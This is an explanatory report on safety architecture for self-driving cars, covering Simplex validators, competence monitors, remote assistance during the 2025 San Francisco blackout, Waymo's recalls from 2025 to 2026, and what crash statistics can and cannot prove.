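In a hybrid planner, rules help choose the trajectory, but a fault in the planner can still produce a dangerous one. Some developers therefore add a validator, a separate component that checks each trajectory before the car follows it. If a trajectory fails the check, a simpler fallback takes over and usually stops the car. People may then remotely help the car continue its trip.

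### Switching while there is still room to stop

The standard pattern for such checks is the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) attributes the idea to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists three parts:

- A high-performance controller does the normal work but has no guarantee of safety. In a car, this could be a neural planner.
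- A safe controller handles dangerous situations in a simple way, typically by stopping.
- A monitor switches from the first controller to the second when necessary.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The learner can make mistakes as long as the instructor takes over in time to prevent a crash.

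The monitor therefore has to identify which states are recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as states from which the safe controller can keep the system safe from then on, so a state can be currently safe but not recoverable.

Suppose the fallback can only brake in its lane, at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s. At 50 km/h, the car covers 2.8 m during the delay and 16.1 m while braking, so it needs 18.9 m to stop. If the monitor triggers the fallback only when a stationary obstacle is 15 m away, the car hits the obstacle at about 24 km/h, even though the fallback works as designed.

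The monitor also needs a margin for what the planner might do before the next check. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the planner could accelerate at 3 m/s² in between, the car might get 1.4 m closer and then need 19.6 m to stop, so the monitor has to switch at 21 m. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) describes three ways to make this test: shrink the recoverable region by a fixed margin, simulate the next time step, or calculate every state the system could reach in that step.

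On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 26.9 m to stop. If the monitor is still set for a dry road and switches at 21 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h. As with safe following distances, always assuming a wet road would be too cautious for ordinary driving.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this problem for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They calculate the recoverable region for the current conditions and switch between several fallback controllers to give the main controller as much freedom as possible. In their tests, the system stayed safe both when they introduced faults and when a policy trained by behavioural cloning was in control.

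The fallback can be simpler than a complete second driver. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system that avoids hitting the ground with a predefined roll and pull-up. It also describes designs that keep the most recently calculated safe trajectory, so the system can return to it at any time. A car could store a safe way to stop along with every plan it approves. However, stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may only replace one hazard with another.

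### Giving the planner a second chance

A validator can check for collisions only with obstacles it knows about. Perception Simplex, a version for automated vehicles, therefore has its own obstacle detector, which uses lidar and a conventional algorithm instead of a neural network. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain that this detector provably finds an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

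y ≥ kx + b

The values of k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With the invented values k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m, the detector would find anything at least 0.5 m tall at 30 m and anything at least 1 m tall at 80 m. It would offer no guarantee of finding a plank 10 cm high at any distance. Developers can use the minimum height at each distance to calculate the highest speed at which the car can stop for the obstacles the detector is guaranteed to find.

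Perception Simplex detects whether an obstacle exists but not what it is, and its only response is a full stop. *Synergistic Simplex* gives the planner another chance first:

1. If the planned action passes the safety check, the car carries it out.
2. If it fails, the safety layer sends the violated limits to the planner and requests a new action.
3. If the new action passes, the car carries that out.
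4. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

If the planner has overlooked a parked van, for instance, it might now steer around the van instead of leaving the fallback to stop the car. The safety proof is short because every action the car takes has either passed the check or comes from the fallback. But the proof assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action and that the fallback always has a safe one available.

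### What companies describe

In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described a separate onboard layer that checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so a separate check need not consist of hand-written rules. A learned validator may handle exceptions better than a fixed list of rules, but it is not the simple, verifiable component that the Simplex proofs rely on. The evidence for its safety comes from testing, as it does for the planner. Waymo calls the layer a "hard backstop" but does not report how often it rejects a trajectory or misses a dangerous one.

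Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz use two complete driving systems in parallel. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes an end-to-end network alongside a conventional safety stack, with redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Nvidia says the network does the core driving and the conventional stack adds guardrails. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the car picks the safest and most comfortable of the proposed paths, usually the network's.

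The Mercedes-Benz CLA, which uses this design for driver assistance, was Euro NCAP's best performer of 2025. That award covers crash protection and assistance functions such as emergency braking, so it does not measure how well one stack detects the other's errors. Soares says in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that a new S-Class intended for future robotaxi services will also run both stacks.

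Mobileye, which developed the RSS formulas, has described a design with three parts called Primary, Guardian and Fallback. The Guardian checks the Primary's answer, and the car uses the Fallback's answer if the Guardian rejects the Primary's. The result is correct as long as no more than one of the three is wrong. For example, if the Guardian wrongly rejects a good answer, the Fallback still supplies a good one. If each part failed independently in one case in 1,000, at least two would fail together in about three cases in a million. Mobileye also uses separate perception systems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar.

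### The case for end-to-end learning

Tesla and the British company Wayve rely more heavily on a single learned system. According to the release notes for version 12 of Tesla's driver-assistance software, an end-to-end network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving in cities. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software work, argued in 2025 that many trade-offs in driving are too hard to write down as rules. One of his examples was a large puddle that a car could avoid by entering the oncoming lane, which would normally be dangerous but was reasonable there because the car could see that nobody was coming. Wayve argues that a network trained end to end can adapt to new cities and vehicles without detailed maps or hand-written driving rules.

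In the puddle example, a validator that forbids entering the oncoming lane rejects a sensible trajectory, and the fallback may brake hard in front of the car behind. Developers can reduce such false rejections by having the validator reject only trajectories about to cause a collision, but it then misses mistakes that take longer to become dangerous.

Waymo trains its driving model end to end, though it objects that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system reaches its decisions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains that, besides a trajectory, the model produces readable objects and road features, which other software can use to check the trajectory. A developer can therefore get the benefits of joint training and still add a validator.

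The companies' statements do not compare the same planner with and without a validator, so they do not show which approach is safer on the road. The best evidence for a separate check comes from simulation. In the *Mosaic* study, a shared collision check with harder braking reduced collisions for both planners.

### Two components with the same blind spot

Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 10,000 hours, and a validator misses 1% of these trajectories. If the two fail independently, one dangerous trajectory gets through in a million hours. Now suppose that 10% of the dangerous trajectories result from an error that also affects the validator, so it misses all of them. It then misses 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 10.9%, and one gets through about every 92,000 hours, or 11 times as often. Halving the validator's own error rate to 0.5% would extend this only to 96,000 hours. (All these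 numbers are invented.)

An error can affect both components in several ways. They may use the same dirty camera, or be networks trained on the same recordings, none of which contains an overturned lorry. They may also share an assumption, such as *Mosaic*'s forecast that a stationary car will stay still.

Waymo's validator is separate from the component that generates trajectories, but the two may share sources of information. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* says that the World Decoder produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them. If the decoder misjudges where a cyclist is heading, the error may affect both the plan and the check. Waymo does not explain what other information the validator has. Nvidia's two stacks use different methods but run on a single chip, according to RoboHorizon. Kani mentions redundant hardware but does not specify which failures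 it covers.

Two components can meet a formal definition of independence and still fail from the same cause. Bansal and colleagues let their safety layer use the planner's lane detection if no information flows between the lane detector and the obstacle detector. Their example of such independence is two detectors that use the same sensor data. Fog could mislead both detectors, even though a fault in one can't spread to the other. Developers can test for this by disturbing the shared input and counting how often both detectors fail.

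### Monitoring competence

A competence monitor estimates whether a learned component is reliable in the current situation. In 2020, the Dutch research organisation TNO built one for a neural network that predicts whether another vehicle is about to cut in. The monitor combines two sources of information (Paardekooper, Visser and Pauwels, 2020, in *Meaningful Control of Autonomous Systems*).

The first is a density estimate for each input, such as the other vehicle's speed or acceleration. The method places a small curve at every value in the training data and adds the curves. A new value far from the recorded ones has a low density. Because each input has its own estimate, the method can miss unusual combinations. A speed of 30 m/s and a gap of 5 m may each be common in the recordings but rarely occur together.

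The second is a knowledge graph, which represents vehicles, lanes and the relations between them. Hand-written rules give each item a value for importance and a value for uncertainty. An entrance lane is important because someone may come out of it, and its uncertainty is high when other vehicles hide it. *A Hybrid-AI Approach for Competence Assessment of Automated Driving Functions* (Comi, Grappiolo and colleagues, 2021) combines these values in a weighted average, then uses a straight-line forecast to predict competence over the next two seconds. If competence is below a threshold, the system should hand control to a human driver or a backup system.

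Suppose competence is 1 minus the average doubt, weighted by importance. With invented values, a scene might contain the following:

| Item | Importance | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar motorcycle | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Partly hidden entrance lane | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The car's own lane | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The weighted average doubt is 1.36 / 1.9 = 0.72, so competence is 0.28. If ten ordinary cars join the scene, each with an importance of 0.75 and a doubt of 0.1, competence rises to 0.78, although the motorcycle is still there. Paardekooper and colleagues acknowledge that the simple average is a limitation.

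The monitor was tested on two scenes in the CARLA simulator. In the first, a single car cut in at a safe distance on an otherwise empty road. Some inputs were unusual enough that the density estimate alone would have led to a handover to the driver, but the knowledge graph gave a higher competence because the car posed no threat. The second scene, based on a real crash near Bathmen in the Netherlands, included a lorry hidden on an entrance lane and a motorcycle, a type of vehicle missing from the training data. The monitor correctly gave a low competence.

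The first scene shows that a knowledge graph can prevent a false alarm. The second is weaker evidence for the graph. All but two of the inputs were outside the training data, so the density estimate should already have been low. Two scenes designed by the researchers also can't show how often the monitor would be right in traffic.

TNO later tried a broader measure. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, define it as

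competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

Coverage is the number of similar scenes in the training data divided by a target number, capped at 1. If the target is 2,000 and the data contain 500 similar scenes, coverage is 0.25. With a complexity of 0.4, competence is 0.15.

The researchers trained a planner on recordings from Singapore and tested it on recordings from Boston. The correlation between competence and four measures of the planner's error was between −0.09 and −0.10, so competence accounted for about 1% of the variation in error. The planner sometimes did well in scenes with low competence, for example by staying stopped behind a stationary vehicle. The graph also leaves out traffic lights, so a junction with dark signals would look like any other junction, and the Singapore recordings contain more than 100,000 snapshots of junctions.

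### Where a car may stop

When a Level 4 system cannot continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition. Pulling into a parking space leaves the road clear, but it takes longer than stopping in the lane and requires working perception. A car with a failed sensor may only be able to stop in the lane. The right choice also depends on how stopping would affect others, since a stopped car is usually a nuisance but may delay an emergency response if it is in front of a fire station.

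The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants SAE's definition to set a minimum standard for such stops. He argues that a vehicle is at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while waiting for help. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 may be more accurate, because the system depends on a person to complete the task.

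Waymo's cars can request help from remote assistants, who answer questions but do not drive. A person may immediately recognise a lane closure that the car's software cannot identify with confidence. But the answer must arrive in time, and the car needs something safe to do until then.

### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a junction with dark traffic signals as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, however, a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it could proceed, and waited for the reply.

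Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds text messages between the mayor and Waymo's chief executive.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals, without notable problems at first |
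| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers take longer |
| 17:46 | The mayor writes that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| 20:24 | The chief executive writes that all reported locations are clear |

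The service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, at most 63, people retrieved it. The 1,593 stops include those caused by congestion and other drivers, so dividing that total by the number of dark signals wouldn't give the rate at which the cars got stuck at them.

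Accounts of the effect on emergency services differ. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) quotes a city supervisor as saying that stalled cars had kept emergency vehicles from reaching the substation. A car can delay a fire engine without first responders moving it, so Waymo's two cases do not rule out more disruption.

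Accounts of the cause also differ somewhat. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed, and that 63 reportedly stopped in junctions. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention a network failure. An observer on the street can't tell whether a stopped car is unable to reach an assistant or is waiting in a queue for one.

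In either case, the cars usually recognised the dark signals and had a suitable rule for them. This differs from the earlier examples of ontological uncertainty, in which a category was missing. The safeguard for doubtful cases failed because the outage made many cars need help at once from a limited number of people.

### How the queue grows

Suppose 400 cars share 20 remote assistants, each of whom takes 30 seconds to answer a request. Together, the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one request every 20 minutes, which makes 20 requests a minute across all the cars, so the assistants are busy half the time.

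During a power failure, each moving car sends a request every five minutes. At first that makes 80 a minute, twice what the assistants can handle, and the number of waiting cars grows by about 40 a minute. The growth then slows because a waiting car sends no new requests. If N cars are waiting, the queue stops growing when

(400 − N) / 5 = 40

which gives N = 200. About 126 cars are waiting after five minutes and 173 after ten. In the long run, half the fleet is stationary at any moment, and each car waits about five minutes for an answer. A fourfold increase in requests has turned a wait of seconds into one of minutes.

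The queue could easily be worse. If a fifth of the answers arrive after the situation has changed and the cars have to ask again, only 32 answers a minute are useful, and N rises to 240. The order of answers also matters. Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, and answering the second car in a line does not help until the first one moves.

Doubling the number of assistants would roughly match the demand in the example, but would leave most of them idle on ordinary days. According to CBS News, Waymo has about 70 people available at any time for its global fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) put that fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles, or about 36 for each person available. It also quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who wants federal rules requiring backup remote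 operations for catastrophic failures.

Waymo mainly reduced the number of requests. Its staff can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they need confirmation less often. In the example, halving the requests would have the same effect as doubling the staff. An automatic alert now warns Waymo when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The drawback is that when a car doesn't request confirmation, no person checks whether it is wrong about the junction.

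Neither change helps if the connection fails, so the car also needs a time limit after which it pulls over or continues cautiously on its own. A competence monitor's threshold for requesting help also has to allow for emergencies. A threshold that produces a reasonable number of requests on an ordinary day may overwhelm the assistants when an earthquake, flood or blackout raises uncertainty across the whole fleet at once.

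After the outage, Waymo's cars added to another traffic jam in the city. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July. Later that month, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reported on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

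## What robotaxi service shows

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, so most of the public evidence on how driverless cars fail in traffic concerns its fleet. Much of it comes from recalls, in which a company notifies NHTSA of a safety defect. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, and the cars often stay in service. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that federal law requires the notice even if the company has already fixed the defect. That recall, from May 2025, covered software that had sometimes failed to detect chains, gates and similar barriers, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes.

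In the failures involving chains and gates, the system did not recognise the hazard. Better perception would not prevent the kind of failure seen in several later cases, where the system recognised the hazard but responded too weakly or gave another aim more weight.

### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals and to stay stopped. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 cars on 10 December.

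Waymo's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had stopped or were stopping for the buses, but Waymo had also designed them not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the system sometimes determined that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

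The cars had the feature for priority vehicles before, and it had not caused this behaviour. A change to the prediction component made another component act wrongly. Waymo responded by ranking staying stopped for a bus above getting out of the way. A rulebook would have made this order explicit, but its author would still have had to realise that a school bus can call for both stopping and making way.

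The August release probably does not explain every incident. Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September and dates the first resulting event to 22 September. But the six cases counted by the Atlanta school district began in May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Waymo's engineers also found the defect while studying an increase in such events, which suggests that some had happened before.

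Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the school district's letter of 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of these, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The five violations are weak evidence that the update failed, because some of the cars may not have received it yet.

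Later incidents are stronger evidence. NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to determine whether the update had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. However, citations cover only cases the authorities pursue, and school buses run much less in summer.

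At least one incident after the update had a different immediate cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, says that on 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

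The car had done what a competence monitor is supposed to make it do, which is to stop and ask when in doubt. But it need not have treated the answer as certain. Suppose the car's own estimate was an 80% probability that the signals were active, and that assistants are right 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability is

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

These numbers are invented, but a 17% risk would be far too high for driving past children, and waiting a little longer has almost no downside. A car that combines the assistant's answer with its own estimate would have stayed where it was or asked again.

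### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. The recall covered 3,791 cars.

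Here the system recognised the hazard but responded too weakly. Slowing down gave the sensors more time, but the depth of muddy water is hard to judge from the surface at any speed. The car also needed a fallback for when the depth remained uncertain, such as stopping before it reached the water.

Waymo had no final remedy when it filed the recall, and NHTSA required an amended report describing one. In the meantime, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This is prevention in Gansch and Adee's sense, and it works only if Waymo can predict where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The recall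 concerned only faster roads, so the restrictions may not have applied to those streets.

### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The following June it recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents:

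- In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The system had not recognised the signs.
- In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. Waymo attributes this to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

The Phoenix incidents are clear failures of recognition. The Bay Area ones could be that, a wrong priority or both.

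All 13 incidents happened on three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet similar cones, whereas one human driver misreading a sign does not make the next driver misread it. Statistically, the 13 incidents may be closer to three independent observations than to 13.

After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how the cars identified closures and responded to them. These measures did not prevent the Bay Area incidents a month later. A broader software update in June improved recognition, gave construction zones more priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down as soon as they detect that they may be in such a zone, even if the system is not sure. Waymo also let remote assistants do more when a car enters a construction zone, and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

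### California's freeway ban

In early November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another Waymo tried to overtake police who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all lanes to hold back the traffic behind them (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

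California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents had happened after Waymo took corrective action in response to those in May. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then also suspended freeway trips in other states. It continued its service on ordinary streets, which provides more than half a million trips a week.

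On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 cars over closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that the filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, none of the incidents caused a collision or injury, and Waymo was still working on a remedy.

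The published accounts do not establish whether the cars failed to recognise these closures or gave something else priority. The cause of the behaviour in the traffic break is also unclear. A planner that treated the police cars as slow traffic would try to pass them, but the system may instead have identified them as police and misjudged what the officers wanted. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. That might not help in a traffic break, which has no cones or signs. If the software had no category for a rolling roadblock, the uncertainty was ontological.

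### An officer out of sight

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, also for 4,488 cars, over their behaviour at junctions where police direct traffic. According to the summary of the filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo stopped on 8 May 2026 when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

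The system had recognised the officer's signal and obeyed it, then stopped obeying when it could no longer see the officer. Recognising officers and their gestures is difficult, but here the car also needed to remember the order. In temporal logic, the rule is roughly

always: officer signals stop ⇒ stay stopped until an officer signals go

Under this rule, the obligation continues even if the car loses sight of the officer, because only a new signal ends it. The rule would need an exception for an officer who leaves without giving a new signal, and that might be a good time for the car to ask a remote assistant. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November.

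The crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA can omit the most informative part of such an event. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a Waymo report that probably describes this crash, although the day is blacked out. It lists a crash in Austin at 8 mph, with no reported injuries. According to the narrative, the car stopped where police were directing traffic and moved off after the crossing traffic cleared. The narrative leaves out that the car had lost sight of an officer.

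### What the documents leave out

| Recall | Cars | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Another aim outweighed the hazard |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Recognised, but the response was too weak |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Not recognised in Phoenix; not recognised or outweighed in the Bay Area |
| Closed lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Unclear |
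| Police directions, November 2026 | 4,488 | Recognised, then disregarded once the officer was hidden |

A recall covers every car that ran the software, not just those that failed. For the school bus investigation, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) used an initial estimate of 2,000 cars. Waymo counted 3,067 for the recall, and the query of November 2026 covers 2,895. The latest figure may be lower than the recall count because Waymo has since retired some of the cars.

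These documents rarely show whether a neural network or a hand-written rule failed. The cause field on NHTSA's recall form is blank in the reports on school buses, flooded roads and construction zones. Waymo's description of the school-bus defect would fit a learned policy, badly weighted planning objectives or a written rule acting on a wrong forecast. Failing to recognise a sign suggests a problem in perception, which is usually learned, but the developers may have given the network no category for that sign. The recalls therefore help little in choosing between end-to-end and hybrid designs.

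Even less is public about other operators. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox have to file recalls and crash reports under the same federal rules as Waymo, but in 2025 Tesla had the narratives in its robotaxi crash reports withheld as confidential, so outsiders could see that a crash had happened but not how. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Chinese companies do not report crashes in China to NHTSA, so its data cannot be used to compare their service there with Waymo's. An operator with few known failures may be safer than Waymo, but it may also drive or disclose less.

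### The crash record

Waymo's main evidence for its safety is a comparison with human drivers that covers more than 170 million driverless miles. For each type of crash, it calculates

reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes / Waymo miles) / (human crashes / human miles)

The human crash rate comes from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the areas where Waymo operates, adjusted for where its cars drive most. In December 2025, Waymo claimed a 91% reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Its claim rose to 92% in June 2026, as Engadget reports, and to 95% by September 2026.

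Chance alone could not plausibly explain a reduction this large, even with few crashes. For example, if human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo had three, the reduction would be about 92%. If crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction would be between 78% and 98%.

A systematic difference between the two groups could explain part of it, however:

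- Robotaxis spend part of their time empty. A crash that would have injured a passenger then injures nobody in the car.
- The comparison is with average drivers in cars of all ages, not with a careful and competent driver in a modern car.
- Waymo can pause its service in bad weather, while many people still have to drive.
- Police never hear about many minor human crashes, whereas Waymo has to report even minor ones. Without a correction, this makes Waymo look worse, but it matters little for serious injuries.

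NPR reports that analyses by the technology website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. Outside analysts still depend heavily on crash reports that Waymo files itself. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

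A robotaxi fleet can have a low crash rate and still have the failures that led to the recalls. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus defect or from the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026, so these drives count as safe miles in the crash statistics. Whether a child steps out just as a car passes a bus is partly luck. A crash rate also doesn't measure whether a car approached a school with enough caution, which is at issue in the federal inquiries into the Santa Monica collision.

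### What miles without a death can prove

Deaths are too rare for Waymo's mileage to settle much. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of none in N miles is e^(−rN). This falls to 5% when rN = ln 20, or about 3. After N miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

r ≤ 3/N

The US traffic death rate was 1.26 per 100 million miles in 2023, and NHTSA's early estimate for 2024 was 1.20. A fleet needs to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than 1.26. It needs 250 million to show the same for 1.20, so the required mileage rises as human drivers become safer. A fleet with no deaths in 200 million miles could still have a rate of up to 1.5 per 100 million, which is above the human average.

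A safe fleet can easily fail this test. A fleet with a true rate of 0.24 deaths per 100 million miles, a fifth of the human rate, would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 250 million miles. With one death, the bound rises to 4.7/N, and the fleet needs 395 million miles to bring it down to the human rate of 1.20. With two deaths, it needs 525 million miles.

The result also depends on which deaths count. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. The national rate includes such deaths regardless of fault, so leaving them out for the robotaxi alone would bias the comparison. The national rate also covers rural roads and freeways, where speeds are higher than on the city streets robotaxis mostly use. A fair human rate for those streets would probably be lower, which would make the required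 distance longer.

For a specific hazard, N should be the number of encounters with it. If a fleet passed 300 closed freeway lanes without entering one, the bound would be 3/300, or 1% per encounter. A fleet that met 100 closures a week could still enter one a week on average. Driving another 100 million miles on streets without closures would not change the bound.

### New software and new roads

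A crash rate over past miles is an average over the software versions that drove them. The release behind the school-bus recall was in wide use from mid-September until Waymo began replacing it on 5 November 2025. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at 2 million miles a week, so this release drove about 15 million miles. With no deaths in that distance, the upper bound on its death rate is 20 per 100 million miles, about 17 times the human rate.

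A cumulative figure can also hide a bad software release. Suppose one version tripled the serious-crash rate for 15 million of 170 million miles. The overall rate would rise by only 18%, and the published reduction would fall from 92% to just under 91%.

Waymo can reply that each release keeps most of the previous software and must pass tests before it reaches the cars. A crash rate that stays low through many releases is evidence that this process works. But the process also let through the release that made cars drive past stopped school buses, and crash statistics alone would not have revealed the problem.

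The average error in use is the sum of q(x) × error(x), where q(x) is the frequency of situation x. A new release changes error(x), while a new city or road type changes q(x). Waymo built most of its record on city streets, which also have closed lanes and police officers but lower speeds. At 65 mph a car has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy as at 25 mph, and it reaches a row of cones in less than half the time. When California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, public freeway service there was about a year old and had already stopped once for more than a month.
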